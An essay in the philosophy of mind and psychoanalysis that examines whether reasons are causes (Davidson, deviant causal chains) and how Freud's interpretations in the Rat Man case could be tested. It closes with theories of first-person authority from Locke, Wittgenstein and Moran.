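Davidson also describes a man who does something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. The man presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. He doubts that the tenth will come out, but if it does, he has made ten copies intentionally.

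Anscombe's example is persuasive about what the shopper intends to buy, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of two reasons moved him. He may know without looking that he intends to buy butter, and still be a poor judge of whether he wants it for the cake or because his doctor has told him not to eat it. Similarly, Ana's authority about whether she intended to stay at home doesn't obviously extend to her reason for staying, which is what Paul is asking about.

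### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson himself set out the most serious difficulty for his view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His wish and his belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason, or even intentionally.

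Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The chain can also go wrong outside the body. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong tried to exclude such cases by requiring events to follow roughly the route the agent had in mind. This excludes the pig case, since the man had planned to kill with a bullet, but not the climber's, because the trouble there arises between his wish and the movement of his hand.

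So Davidson has to say that a reason must cause an act *in the right way*. In 1963 he thought he could explain what this meant without presupposing the idea of acting intentionally. Later he wrote that he despaired of doing so, and called the resulting account "incomplete and unsatisfactory".

This weakens his challenge to Melden. He had complained that the alternatives left the "because" unexplained, and he can't fully explain it either. But deviant chains show only that causation isn't sufficient for acting on a reason. None of them is a case of someone acting on a reason that didn't help cause the act, and it is hard to think of a convincing one.

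### What follows for Ana's answer

If Davidson is right, Ana is saying that she wanted to sleep and that this wish kept her at home. She may have special authority about what she wanted. She will usually also be right about what kept her at home, but she can be sincere and still be wrong. So Paul isn't misusing the word "reason" when he looks for evidence, and experiments that vary the causes of a choice can bear directly on the reasons people give for it.

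If Davidson is wrong, Ana isn't claiming to know a cause, and nobody can refute her merely by finding one. But staying at home because of the train still differs from staying at home because of the speech, and a philosopher who denies that the difference is causal has to say what it is. It might lie in what Ana was thinking when she decided, or in what she would have done if the director had cancelled the speech. Paul could investigate either.

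Ana's account would be final only if the difference lay solely in what she sincerely says. Then, even if she had stopped thinking about the train, heard about the speech and watched films until one o'clock, she would have acted because of the train as long as she came to believe so by Friday. Few people would accept this. So rejecting Davidson's view of reasons isn't enough to protect people's accounts of their own motives from evidence.

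### A cause in the mind that is not a reason

Suppose Ana's wish to avoid the party had upset her so much that it gave her a migraine, and the migraine kept her in bed. Her wish, like the climber's, would have caused her to miss the party without being her reason for missing it. Some of the motives Freud attributed to his patients may work like this. They would be neither considerations the patient acts on nor purely physical causes.

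Davidson worked out this possibility in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, which grew out of his 1978 Ernest Jones Lecture to British psychoanalysts. His simplest example is a young man who very much wishes he had a well-turned calf. The wish causes him to believe he has one, but it is no evidence that he does. A blow on the head might also cause a false belief, but the blow would not count as a bad reason. Wishful thinking is irrational because its cause is a mental state whose content does not support the belief it produces.

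A second example comes from Freud's paper on the Rat Man, although it concerns another patient. A man in a park picks up a branch from the path and throws it into a hedge. On the way home he worries that it may be sticking out, so he gets off his tram, goes back and returns the branch to the path. Davidson adds to the story that the man thinks going back isn't worth the trouble. The man's wish to move the branch is a reason to go back, though he judges that other considerations outweigh it. The wish also causes him to ignore his own principle of doing what he thinks best, but it is not a reason to ignore that principle.

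A mental state often causes another without being a reason for it when the two belong to different people. In Davidson's example, I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden. You crave a closer look and come in. My wish caused your craving but wasn't your reason for anything, and you may not have known about it. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person if the mind has partly independent divisions, each with its own fairly coherent beliefs and desires. These divisions can overlap, and he doesn't think of them as little people. He concludes that any satisfactory theory of irrationality must include these ideas of Freud's. Adding unconscious states would let the theory explain more, but they aren't the source of the basic problem.

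The philosopher John Heil thinks Davidson's division of the mind is unnecessary. According to a passage quoted in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, a desire may be stronger than the person's assessment of it warrants. This seems enough to explain many ordinary lapses, such as insulting someone against one's better judgment. Davidson would say that it doesn't explain how a person sets aside a principle he still holds. But he has shown only that dividing the mind is one way to make sense of this. An analyst would need further evidence that a particular patient's mind is divided in a particular place.

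Leslie (1998), in *Freud after Wittgenstein*, rejects Davidson's defence altogether and maintains that Freud confused reasons with causes. On her view, an analyst persuades patients to see their behaviour under new descriptions. She points out that telling a patient how people with his family history generally behave wouldn't bring him to see why *he* behaves as he does. She may well be right about how treatment works. But the patient could see his behaviour in a new way and still be mistaken about what caused it, and Davidson's remark about burns shows that a new description may include a claim about the cause.

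### Wishes and phantasies

The philosopher Jim Hopkins also treats motives as causes. In *Wittgenstein, Interpretation, and the Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, he argues that we understand people by treating what they say and what they do as effects of the same motives. If Ana says she is tired of the office and then applies for jobs elsewhere, we take one desire to explain both. Hopkins thinks Freud extended this everyday practice to dreams, slips and symptoms, attributing motives that nobody had considered before.

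The extension needs a kind of motive that works differently from Davidson's primary reasons. Freud reported that when he ate something salty in the evening, he would dream of drinking. His thirst caused the dream, but he didn't dream *in order to* quench it, as he might have walked to the kitchen for a glass of water. In other work Hopkins describes wish-fulfilment on this model. A desire produces an imagined satisfaction, which may quieten it for a while although nothing in the world has changed. Sebastian Gardner, another British philosopher, has argued along similar lines that unconscious wishes and *phantasies* can affect people without a second rational agent inside them making plans. (Psychoanalysts often use the spelling with "ph" for unconscious imagining.)

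This spares the analyst from having to credit the patient with hidden beliefs about how to get what he wants. But those beliefs also limit which motives one can plausibly attribute to someone. If Ana went to the station to avoid Ben, she must have thought he wouldn't be there. A phantasy doesn't have to make sense in this way, so it is easier to find one that fits. The salty supper is independent evidence of thirst in the dream of drinking, but there is no comparably simple evidence to check when Freud reads Lanzer's rats as children.

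### What Lanzer was doing when he cringed

Lanzer's behaviour on the sofa is a good test of these ideas because he explained it in two ways, first as delicacy and then as fear of a beating. Suppose the fear gave him a reason in Davidson's sense. He wanted to avoid a beating, believed that Freud might give him one, and moved out of reach.

Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, thinks it implausible that Lanzer consciously believed a respectable Viennese doctor would thrash him in the consulting room. Lear argues that if we said Lanzer believed it unconsciously, we would be inferring this from the concept of fear, not from anything Freud had observed. People who fear something normally think it dangerous, so if Lanzer was afraid but did not consciously believe he was in danger, it seems he must have believed it unconsciously. That belief would need others to support it, for instance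 that Freud resembled his father, and soon Lanzer would have a second mind with reasons of its own.

Lear suggests instead that Lanzer was afraid of Freud without believing, consciously or unconsciously, that Freud would hit him. Adults can usually calm a fear by thinking about whether the danger is real. Lear thinks Lanzer had never learned to do this. As a small boy he had flown into a rage while his father was beating him. He knew no swear words, so he shouted "You lamp! You towel! You plate!" His father was so shaken that he stopped. According to Freud, Lanzer believed the episode had made him a coward, afraid of the violence of his own rage. He was terrified of blows for the rest of his life, and would creep away and hide when his father beat one of the other children.

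On Lear's account, Lanzer came to cringe whenever his anxiety grew too strong. Jumping up and covering his face stopped him from talking, so the feeling couldn't develop into anything he could understand. Lanzer didn't recognise this effect, but Lear thinks he eventually began to use the reaction, without knowing it, to keep such feelings away.

Davidson's model can accommodate some of this. Lanzer's old fear of his father could have caused his fear of Freud, although his father's temper was no reason to expect violence from anyone else. The old fear would then be a mental cause that isn't a reason, which fits what Freud says about transference. The model is harder to defend if it also requires Lanzer to have believed that Freud was dangerous. Someone who thinks his doctor is about to hit him doesn't usually keep coming back and lying down. A defender could say the belief was confined to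 one part of Lanzer's mind, but would need evidence for this beyond the cringing.

An account in terms of phantasy might begin with Lanzer's remark that Freud ought to turn him out and that he deserved nothing better. Perhaps he wished to be punished, and the imagined beating provided the punishment. But Freud describes him as terrified, and someone can feel that he deserves punishment without wanting it.

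Lear's reading gains some support from the earlier session in which Lanzer got up from the sofa while telling the captain's story. He wasn't insulting Freud then, so he had less reason to expect a blow, but he was again about to say something he could hardly bear. This is evidence that strong anxiety made him break off, but it doesn't show that he had unconsciously adopted the reaction as a way of avoiding his feelings. He might have acquired a habit of flinching as a child that returned under stress. To support the stronger claim, we would want to know whether he jumped up just as particular feelings were emerging, and whether he did so less often as he became able to talk about them. Lear says he is only describing what might have been going on in such a man.

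Whether Lanzer unconsciously believed that Freud would beat him would have mattered to the treatment. If he did, becoming aware of the belief would let him see that it was unfounded. If he didn't, Freud would be teaching him to give a false account of himself, which Lanzer might sincerely accept. His second explanation could then be right that he was afraid but wrong that he got up to avoid a beating.

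## How Freud's reading could be tested: agreement, cure and outside evidence

Freud reports that Lanzer came to believe in his old hostility towards his father, and that he recovered. Freud also made a guess about Lanzer's early childhood that Lanzer's mother, who was still alive and remembered those years, could check. If "You hated your father" is a claim about what caused Lanzer's fears, then his agreement, his recovery and his mother's memories may all be evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it would have been if Freud had been wrong.

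### What a yes is worth

Suppose Ana is trying to say how she felt when Ben got the job. Paul suggests "overlooked", and she says, "Yes, that's the word." Her agreement more or less makes it the right word, because they were looking for one she would accept. Wittgenstein thought a patient's agreement worked the same way.

If Paul asks whether she had decided to stay at home before she heard about the director's speech, and she says yes, she is speaking as a witness. Her answer is good evidence because she was there and he wasn't, though her memory may be wrong.

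Now suppose Paul has told her every lunchtime for a month that she is envious, and she eventually agrees and means it. His persistence might have led her to agree whether or not she was envious. If so, her agreement is very little evidence of envy.

When Lanzer told Freud that he had meant to hurt his brother with the toy gun, he was reporting an intention he remembered. When he said he was afraid of Freud, he was describing a feeling he had at the time, and few people would overrule him. But he had no memory of wishing his father dead before the age of six. He could infer the wish, as Freud did, or take Freud's word for it.

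Lanzer had plenty of opportunity to accept Freud's ideas on Freud's authority. At the first interview Freud asked him why he put such emphasis on his sexual life, and Lanzer answered that this was what he knew about Freud's theories (quoted in Künstlicher). Freud then taught him more of them, including the rule that every fear corresponds to a former wish. The psychoanalyst Patrick Mahony, in the encyclopedia entry *'Notes Upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis' (Rat Man)*, calls this "conspicuous indoctrination".

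Suppose, for illustration, that patients eventually accept 90 per cent of correct interpretations and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If an interpretation starts with a 50 per cent chance of being right, a yes raises that chance to only about 53 per cent, while a lasting no lowers it to about 33 per cent. So if patients usually come round to the analyst's view, we should give a lasting no more weight than a yes. Freud gave a no even less weight than a yes, which would make sense only if patients rejected correct interpretations about as often as wrong ones.

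### Freud on his patients' answers

Near the end of his life, Freud (1937) responded in *Constructions in Analysis* to a well-known scientist, whom he doesn't name, who had said that analysts treat their patients on the principle "Heads I win, tails you lose". On that principle, if the patient agrees, the interpretation is right, and if he disagrees, that is only his resistance. Freud admits that a no is not usually enough to make an analyst give up an interpretation, but he says that analysts don't accept a yes at face value either.

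The paper is mainly about what Freud calls constructions. In a construction, the analyst tells the patient about a whole piece of early life that the patient has forgotten, whereas an interpretation deals with a single item, such as a slip of the tongue. Freud's example is telling a patient that he thought he had his mother to himself until another baby arrived, and was never sure of her afterwards. What Freud told Lanzer about his father and his early sexual desires was also a construction.

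Freud writes that a patient's plain yes to the analyst's construction may mean the patient recognises the truth, may mean nothing, or may be a convenient way of keeping something else hidden. He counts it only if the patient goes straight on to produce new memories that complete and extend the construction. He says a no is occasionally a legitimate disagreement but far more often expresses resistance, which may have nothing to do with the construction. Since every construction leaves out most of what the patient has forgotten, he thinks the only safe conclusion from a no is that the construction is incomplete. But that conclusion isn't safe, because the patient may also say no to a construction that is false.

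Freud has more faith in indirect signs. One is the remark "I've never thought of that", which he says analysts can translate without hesitation as an admission that they are right about the unconscious. But people also say this when they hear something new that is wrong. Another sign is an association that resembles the construction. For example, a colleague brought his young wife to Freud because she refused to have sex. Freud was warning her that this might damage her husband's health or the marriage when the husband interrupted, "The Englishman you diagnosed as suffering from a cerebral tumour has died too." Freud took the puzzling "too" to mean that he was right about the marriage, just as he had been right about the Englishman.

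Perhaps the remark did mean that. If so, it is good evidence that the husband agreed with Freud, better than a polite yes, but it isn't evidence that Freud was right about what would happen to the marriage. An indirect confirmation may show that a patient isn't just pretending to agree, but the patient could still have sincerely accepted a mistake.

Slips of the tongue have a similar weakness. The name Jauner kept appearing in a patient's dreams, and Freud suggested that it stood for *Gauner*, "swindler". The patient meant to reply that this seemed *gewagt*, "far-fetched", but said *jewagt*. The slip suggests that he easily mixed up *g* and *j*. But he had just heard two words that differed only in those letters, which might have been enough to cause the slip.

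### Could an answer count against Freud?

The scientist's joke is a little unfair, because Freud does say what happens when a construction is wrong. The patient seems unaffected by it and answers neither yes nor no. If nothing further develops, the analyst concludes that he made a mistake, and he tells the patient so once he has a better construction. Freud insists that a single mistake does no harm and that he has never misled a patient by suggestion.

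This allows for failure but sets no time limit. Freud says that a patient who doesn't react may only be reacting late. He compares the analyst to a manservant in a farce who answers every question with "All will become clear in the course of future developments." A prediction with no deadline is hard to refute, and the analyst who made it also decides when to stop waiting.

Freud makes a further exception for patients who feel very guilty, want to suffer or don't want the analyst to help them. He says these patients get unmistakably worse when a construction is right or nearly right, and don't change when it is wrong. That may be true of some people, but an analyst who also takes recovery as a good sign could count both improvement and deterioration as support for his construction. To prevent this, the analyst would have to decide which kind of patient he was treating before he saw the result.

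In the 1909 case history, Freud had written that a patient becomes convinced only after he has himself worked over the material he has recovered, and that as long as he is not fully convinced, the analyst must assume there is more material to find. This is humane advice, since it tells analysts not to try to win arguments with patients. But it would also affect the evidence, because if analysts went on working until their patients were convinced, every finished analysis would end in agreement, including those in which the analyst was wrong.

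Freud used the idea of resistance against his critics too, saying that psychoanalysis disturbed their own repressions. In *Freud and his Critics*, a defense of Freud, Robinson (1993) calls this kind of argument entirely out of bounds in intellectual debate, but adds that Freud was probably right about the feelings behind many objections. Likewise, Lanzer's horror at the idea of wishing his father dead may well have had a deeper source, but we can't judge from that whether his objection was correct.

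### The argument from cure

Freud had a better answer to the charge of suggestion. In an introductory lecture published in 1917, he concedes that an analyst can easily turn a patient into a disciple who shares the analyst's mistaken beliefs. But he says this influences only the patient's intellect, not his illness. He argues that the patient will overcome his conflicts only if what the analyst tells him to look for corresponds to something real in him. The standard English translation uses "tally" here, and Adolf Grünbaum named the argument after it in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984).

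Grünbaum finds two premises in the lecture:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of a neurosis.
2. Nobody gets over a neurosis without that insight.

If an analyst treats someone and the neurosis goes for good, the second premise implies that the patient gained correct insight, and the first implies that this insight came from the analysis. So the interpretations that gave the patient the insight were correct. If this argument worked, Freud could point to Lanzer's recovery and wouldn't need his agreement.

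The argument is bold because it exposes the whole theory to evidence about who gets better. Grünbaum thought that seeing the need for it made Freud a sophisticated methodologist. Derksen disputes this in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?* Their dispute doesn't settle whether the argument succeeds, and Grünbaum himself thinks it fails.

The argument fails if anyone recovers from a neurosis without analysis. By the first premise, such a person can't have gained correct insight, and by the second, he can't have recovered without it. Some people do recover untreated, and others recover after treatments that involve no interpretation of the unconscious. Freud himself wrote in 1926 that analysis usually brings about, more quickly and reliably, a good result that might have come by itself in favourable circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that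 nobody recovers without analysis.

Freud could make a weaker claim, for example that insight is one way of recovering from a neurosis and was Lanzer's way. This is compatible with other people recovering on their own. But Lanzer's recovery would no longer prove that the interpretations were correct, because he might have been one of those people.

A patient's feelings about the doctor can also affect a cure. In the same lecture Freud describes a woman whose severe condition went away after he treated her briefly with hypnosis. It came back unchanged when she turned against him, disappeared again when they reconciled, and returned when she became hostile a second time. Her feelings about Freud seem to have mattered more than anything he had told her about herself. He thought analysis avoided this problem because the analyst examines the patient's feelings about him and finally dissolves them,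 so a lasting recovery can't depend on them. That is a reasonable precaution, but the analyst judges whether he has dissolved them by interpreting what the patient says and does, and the argument was meant to establish that such interpretations are reliable.

Freud also says that an analyst can help a patient find something by telling him what to expect, just as it's easier to see a balloon if somebody has told you to look up for one. But other people can check for themselves whether the balloon is there, while an analyst looking for a repressed wish has only the patient's report that he has found it and the change in his symptoms.

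The 1937 paper further weakens the argument from cure. Freud admits that patients quite often fail to remember what they have repressed. If the analysis goes well, they instead become convinced that the construction is true, and he says this has the same therapeutic effect as recovering the memory. He is puzzled that an incomplete substitute should work so well. A critic would suggest that the conviction itself helps, and might help even if the construction were wrong.

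One could test this by comparing patients who received Freud's interpretations with patients who received equal time, warmth and confidence from someone with a different theory. If the first group improved more, the content of the interpretations would probably matter. If both groups improved equally, their recovery would give no special support to Freud's account. *Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy* reads the 1917 lecture as a claim about what should follow if psychoanalysis correctly explains why its patients improve. On this reading, Freud asked a good question but never established that those consequences hold. A trial that shows only that analysis works doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't show why patients improve.

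Freud also appealed to patients with severe psychoses, whom he thought no analyst could have influenced. He says in the lecture that they openly express the same phantasies and symbols that analysts infer in neurotics. Hale (1999) rightly points out that Freud relied on far more than successful treatment. But the psychotic patients would show at most that some people have such phantasies, not that Lanzer had them or that they made him afraid.

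### The weightlifter and the patient

Cioffi, himself a critic of Freud, writes in *Wittgenstein on Freud's ‘abominable mess’* that those who defend the patient's special authority "claim too much and Grunbaum concedes too little". Someone who takes up weightlifting can reasonably credit the weights when his chest gets bigger, and people credit language exercises when their French improves, or a coach when their golf improves, without waiting for a controlled trial. Cioffi asks why a patient may not credit his treatment in the same way when his state of mind improves.

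His answer is that it depends on what has changed. This seems right. People don't start speaking French without learning it, so a learner who can now hold a conversation in French has good evidence that the lessons worked. Anxiety can ease on its own, so if Lanzer merely felt better after some months, he might have felt better anyway. He would have more reason to credit the sessions if he could talk about his father's temper without leaping off the sofa, after weeks of leaping up when he tried.

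Lanzer would still be crediting the sessions, not necessarily Freud's explanation. A golfer can improve with a coach who has a mistaken theory of the swing. Perhaps Lanzer improved because he said terrible things to Freud, an older man, day after day, and Freud didn't hit him. That could be true even if Lanzer had never wished his father dead.

Cioffi also thinks we know more about our own pasts than Grünbaum allows. Our expectations of other people aren't hidden from us the way an undiagnosed cancer is, and someone who returns all his life to an episode when he tries to understand himself may be able to tell that it has influenced him. This is a good objection to anyone who would ignore what patients say until there are statistics. It supports Lanzer's statement that he has crept away from blows ever since he was small, because he remembers doing so, but it doesn't support the claim that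 he had a wish he couldn't remember.

### A beating and a bite

Freud based his most testable claim about Lanzer's childhood on two pieces of evidence. One was Lanzer's thought, when he first had sex, that one might murder one's father for this. The other was a habit he had while studying for an examination after his father's death. Around midnight he would open the door of the flat as though his father were standing outside, then go back into the hall and look at his penis in the mirror.

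Freud conjectured that Lanzer had committed some sexual offence connected with masturbation before the age of six, and that his father had punished him severely for it. Freud supposed that the punishment stopped Lanzer masturbating but left him with a lasting grudge against his father.

To Freud's astonishment, Lanzer replied that his mother had often told him about such a scene, the beating during which he had called his father a lamp, a towel and a plate. He didn't remember it himself, so he asked her again. She said he had been three or four, and that his father had beaten him because he had bitten someone, possibly his nurse. She said nothing to suggest that the offence was sexual.

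The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in "Freud, Kepler, and the Clinical Evidence" (1974) that this was a real test of Freud's theory. Astronomers in Kepler's time couldn't see the shape of a planet's orbit, so they used one part of a theory to work out the planet's positions from their observations, and could then check whether the result agreed with another part. Glymour thinks Freud reasoned in a similar way. Freud used his theory to infer an event from Lanzer's words and habits that neither man could observe or remember, and other evidence that could have supported or contradicted him then turned up.

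The mother's account supported only part of Freud's reading. Freud was right that the father had beaten Lanzer severely when he was very small, but he could have guessed this without psychoanalysis, since many fathers beat their sons in the 1880s and Lanzer's was known for his temper. Her account didn't support the sexual offence, which was the part that came from Freud's theory.

Freud reported this openly and discussed it in a very long footnote. He wrote that analysts are seldom lucky enough to have an adult's reliable testimony about such a scene, then gave two reasons why the mother's account left the question open. The first is that parents prefer not to remember anything sexual about their children, so she may have censored the real offence without knowing it. The second is that the boy may have done something ordinary, for which his nurse or mother scolded him, and reacted so violently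 that his father beat him.

The second explanation gives up the sexual offence, which is a fair response to the evidence. The first keeps it by doubting the witness. She might have been embarrassed, but Freud believes her about the beating, and his only evidence that she left anything out is that his theory led him to expect something else. If her silence can mean either that there was nothing sexual to report or that there was, she could have supported his conjecture but not refuted it.

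Freud also says in the footnote that people remodel their childhood memories as they grow up, usually at puberty, much as nations make up legends about their origins. People give a sexual meaning to events that had none, though he adds that they are probably following traces of a real connection. Freud found signs in Lanzer's dreams of an epic phantasy that joined Lanzer's desire for his mother and sister, the sister's early death and the beating. So even if the boy had only bitten his nurse, the scene could have become sexual in his mind.

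That may be true, and it is a more interesting theory than the first one, but it is much harder to check because it no longer concerns an event that other people could have witnessed. Lanzer's mother could say what he had done at three, but not what he had later imagined about it. Only an analyst could say that, by interpreting his dreams.

Freud later used the bite to explain the rats. In his account, Lanzer saw himself in them because he too had been a dirty little creature that bit people in a rage and suffered terribly for it. This explanation fits well and may even be correct. But Freud had predicted a sexual offence, and he added the bite to his account only after learning about it, so it can't support the theory as a successful prediction would have.

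The mother's story also failed to convince Lanzer. He kept objecting that he couldn't remember the scene. Freud thought this illogical, since both parents had often told him about it. Lanzer was surely wrong to doubt the beating, but he had better grounds for doubting what Freud inferred from it.

### If the mother had said yes

Grünbaum agreed that evidence could count against Freud here. He used the case against Karl Popper, the philosopher who had said that no conceivable human behaviour could refute psychoanalysis. If Freud held that every obsessional neurosis requires an early sexual offence and a punishment, one patient without them is enough to refute him. (Popper might have pointed to the footnote.)

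But suppose the mother had said that it was masturbation after all. Grünbaum objects that this would have confirmed the event without showing that it caused Lanzer's illness. Imagine we found that 80 of 100 men with obsessional neurosis had been punished as small boys for something sexual. If 80 of 100 men without the illness had been punished too, the finding would not support the causal claim. To support it, we would need evidence that the punishment makes a difference to who falls ill, and we cannot get that by studying only patients, however many.

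Even a large difference between the two groups wouldn't prove the theory. Fathers who punish their sons harshly may also pass on an anxious temperament, for example. Still, comparing the groups could show that the theory was wrong, and Freud didn't compare them.

In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum applies a related point to those who say that Freud discovered meanings and not causes. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, for example, said that Freud was doing a psychology of meaning without realising it. Grünbaum thinks such writers misunderstand how a connection in meaning bears on a causal one. The likeness between the boy who bit his nurse and the rats that bite the prisoner gives us a reason to look for a causal link, but doesn't by itself show that there is one.

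His demand for comparisons would be too strict if he applied it to every cause. We can understand why Miss Havisham wears one shoe without comparing her with other jilted brides. Part of Lanzer's own account is also credible without comparing him with other people. He traced his lifelong fear of blows to the beating. The fear closely matches the event, and his family could have said whether he had been bolder before it. A reasonable person might accept that the beating caused this fear and still see no reason to accept that a grudge about masturbation made him worry about 3.80 kronen twenty years later.

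The general theory, though, is hard to test without comparisons. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum recalls proposing one for Freud's view that repressed homosexual wishes cause paranoia. If that is right, paranoia should become rarer where people no longer have to repress such wishes. The result would be hard to interpret, because many other things change in a society at the same time, but it wouldn't depend on what an analyst had told his patients. According to the letter, the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who defended Freud, had also said he hoped someone would eventually devise tests of this kind. Grünbaum adds that his main argument, that the evidence Freud presented fails to support the theory of repression, doesn't depend on such tests.

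### The notes and the published case

Nearly everything we know about Lanzer's treatment comes from Freud. Even the mother's testimony reached Freud through Lanzer. Freud's daily notes are a partial check, because he wrote them before he knew how the case would end, but the surviving ones stop on 20 January 1908, less than four months after treatment began.

The notes contain details that the published case leaves out. Künstlicher mentions that when Freud told Lanzer his terms, Lanzer said he would have to consult his mother, and came back the next day to accept. The notes also record that Freud once gave him a meal. A patient whose analyst has fed him may feel grateful or guilty, and either feeling might affect what he is willing to agree to. Mahony thinks Freud neglected Lanzer's immediate reactions to him, especially the hostile ones, and played down the part women had in Lanzer's life.

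Mahony's most damaging example in *'Notes Upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis' (Rat Man)* concerns the prayers Lanzer used to protect himself, which contained an anagram of his lady's name. On 20 November 1907 Freud told his colleagues in Vienna that Lanzer had not yet disclosed the name, but that one could work it out from the prayers. According to the notes, Freud had known the name since 27 October at the latest. He therefore presented as a successful inference something the patient had already told him. If he had really worked out the name first, this would have been a small but excellent test of his method.

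The published case is also misleading about how long the treatment lasted. Freud writes that it took about a year. Lanzer seems to have come almost daily for little more than three months, then irregularly for another three, and after that only now and then. Mahony concludes from a close comparison with the notes that Freud lied in critical places, constantly making the treatment seem longer than it was. On Mahony's account the mistakes all go in that direction, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

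Freud had reasons to want an impressive result. Lanzer had already consulted Julius Wagner-Jauregg, the most famous psychiatrist in Vienna, and Mahony thinks Freud wanted to make the case a showpiece. Freud gave the Vienna Psychoanalytic Society four reports on the case while it was in progress, and lectured on it at the Salzburg congress. These reasons don't make everything he wrote about Lanzer unreliable. He had no motive to invent the bite, because it spoiled his conjecture. We should be more careful with details that make the method look good, such as the length of the treatment and its success.

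Freud claimed in 1909 that the analysis had completely restored Lanzer's personality. Mahony calls this "a notable exaggeration", though he accepts that Freud calmed Lanzer's panic to some degree and made him better able to work and live with other people. In 1923 Freud added a footnote saying that the analysis had restored his patient's mental health. Simply Psychology's *Ratman (Ernst Lanzer, 1909)* points out that nobody could check this by then, because Lanzer had died in 1914.

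Freud's own standards make this recovery hard to use as evidence. In the 1917 lecture he says analysts distrust early improvements, which may come from suggestion, and don't regard an analysis as complete until they have filled the gaps in the patient's memory. But in the long footnote about the beating he admits he never untangled Lanzer's phantasies about it, because Lanzer felt well enough to stop and had neglected his ordinary life for too long.

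Freud was franker in a private letter to his colleague Carl Jung in October 1909. He wrote that Lanzer was facing life with courage and ability, but that his father complex and the transference still gave him trouble. Eight years later, Freud said that an analyst must dissolve the transference before he can be sure that a patient's recovery doesn't rest on suggestion.

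## What gives first-person statements their authority, and when they lose it

Freud overruled Lanzer when Lanzer said that he had never wanted his father to die, but would hardly have asked him for evidence if he had said that his foot hurt after he knocked it against the stone. Both are sincere statements about Lanzer's own mind. Whether Freud was entitled to treat them so differently depends on why people's statements about themselves normally carry special weight, and whether the explanation extends from pains to wishes and motives.

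Philosophers have variously said that people observe their own mental states, express them, make them up, or interpret them as they would anyone else's. Each idea may be true of some mental states but not others.

### Looking inward

John Locke wrote in 1690 that the mind's awareness of its own workings is so like a sense that we might call it "internal sense". David Armstrong gave a modern version in the 1960s, in which one part of the brain scans another. On this view, when Ana says she is tired, she can do so because something in her has detected her tiredness, while Paul has to go by her yawns. She has authority because she is better placed than he is to know. In his 1915 paper "The Unconscious", Freud similarly compared the way consciousness perceives unconscious processes with the way the sense organs perceive the outside world.

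The inner-sense account covers sensations, beliefs and wishes, and it easily explains mistakes, since any detector can miss things. But it gives Ana much less authority about her motive than about her wishes. Suppose she looks inward on Thursday and finds that she wants to sleep and also wants to avoid the director's speech. To know her motive, she still has to discover which wish is keeping her at home, and it isn't clear that an inner sense could detect that.

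The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker objected that if self-knowledge were like perception, an intelligent and reasonable person could lack it entirely, as a blind person lacks sight. She would learn what she believed only by watching what she did. Shoemaker thought nobody could be like this. One argument for his view is that a reasonable person has to notice when her beliefs conflict, so that she can give one of them up.

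Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) argues against the inner-observation view, but it contains an answer that a defender of the view can use. Moran points out that people constantly revise their beliefs about their surroundings without being aware of it, much as the body regulates its heartbeat. So perhaps someone could be fairly reasonable without knowing what she believed.

Moran has a different objection that is harder to answer. He imagines a person with a perfect inner sense. She knows all her attitudes immediately, and nobody else can correct her. He thinks she would still lack ordinary self-knowledge, because she would be reading her own mind as a telepath might read a stranger's. She could announce that she believed Ben had cheated and still have no view to offer on whether he had. The observation theorist may reply that we want both accurate reports from people and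 a willingness to stand by what they believe, and that his theory explains only the first. That is a fair reply, but in making it the theorist concedes that first-person authority isn't just a matter of being well informed.

### Words in place of a cry

A small child who falls over cries. Adults teach her to say "It hurts", and later she says this instead of crying. It would be silly to ask how she found out that she was in pain. Wittgenstein, as Feyaerts and Vanheule (2017) explain in *Expression and the Unconscious*, invites us to think of "I'm in pain" and "I'm expecting an explosion" as closer to groans and smiles than to descriptions of something the speaker has observed. Feyaerts and Vanheule develop this idea into an account of first-person authority that doesn't rely on inner observation.

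This account is most convincing for pain, but it also works quite well for moods, hopes and present intentions, as with the woman who, instead of throwing another snowball, could have said that she wanted to hit the window. If Ana says "I can't face that speech" on Thursday, her words may express the reluctance that is keeping her at home. It is different if she says on Friday, "I stayed at home because of the train". Freitag would say that this expresses her reason, but her motive is now in the past, and she can't express it in the way a groan expresses present pain.

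A groan is neither true nor false, whereas Ana can lie about being in pain, and a doctor can draw conclusions from what she says. If statements like hers never report anything, then, as Moran complains, Ana is the only person who can't talk about her state of mind. The best reply is to concede that an expression can also be a report. In Moran's own example, someone cries "The brakes don't work", which states a fact and expresses a belief, and perhaps panic. David Finkelstein, another American philosopher, defends a theory of this kind in *Expression and the Inner* (2003), where he holds that "I'm angry" can be true or false and still express the anger, as a scowl does.

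Avowals can be false, so we need to explain why they seldom are. With pain, perhaps the words stay almost as closely tied to the feeling as the cry they replaced. Ana's explanation, "because of the train", is less closely tied to whatever kept her at home. She learned to give such explanations partly by hearing which ones other people accept.

### Making up one's mind

The British philosopher Gareth Evans noticed that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as you would if he had asked whether there will be one, rather than looking inward for the answer. Moran calls this transparency. A person's statement that she believes something meets his Transparency Condition if she makes it by considering the matter itself, and not by observing her behaviour or looking inward. He uses "avowal" only for such statements, a narrower sense than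 the one we have been using.

You can answer whether you believe there will be a war by considering whether war is likely. This is odd, because one question is about your mind and the other is about the world. Moran (2004) argues in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* that you are entitled to answer the first question by way of the second only if your reasons actually determine what you believe. When you conclude that war is unlikely, you are making up your mind, which nobody else can do for you by weighing the evidence. Your authority is therefore more like a decision-maker's than an expert witness's.

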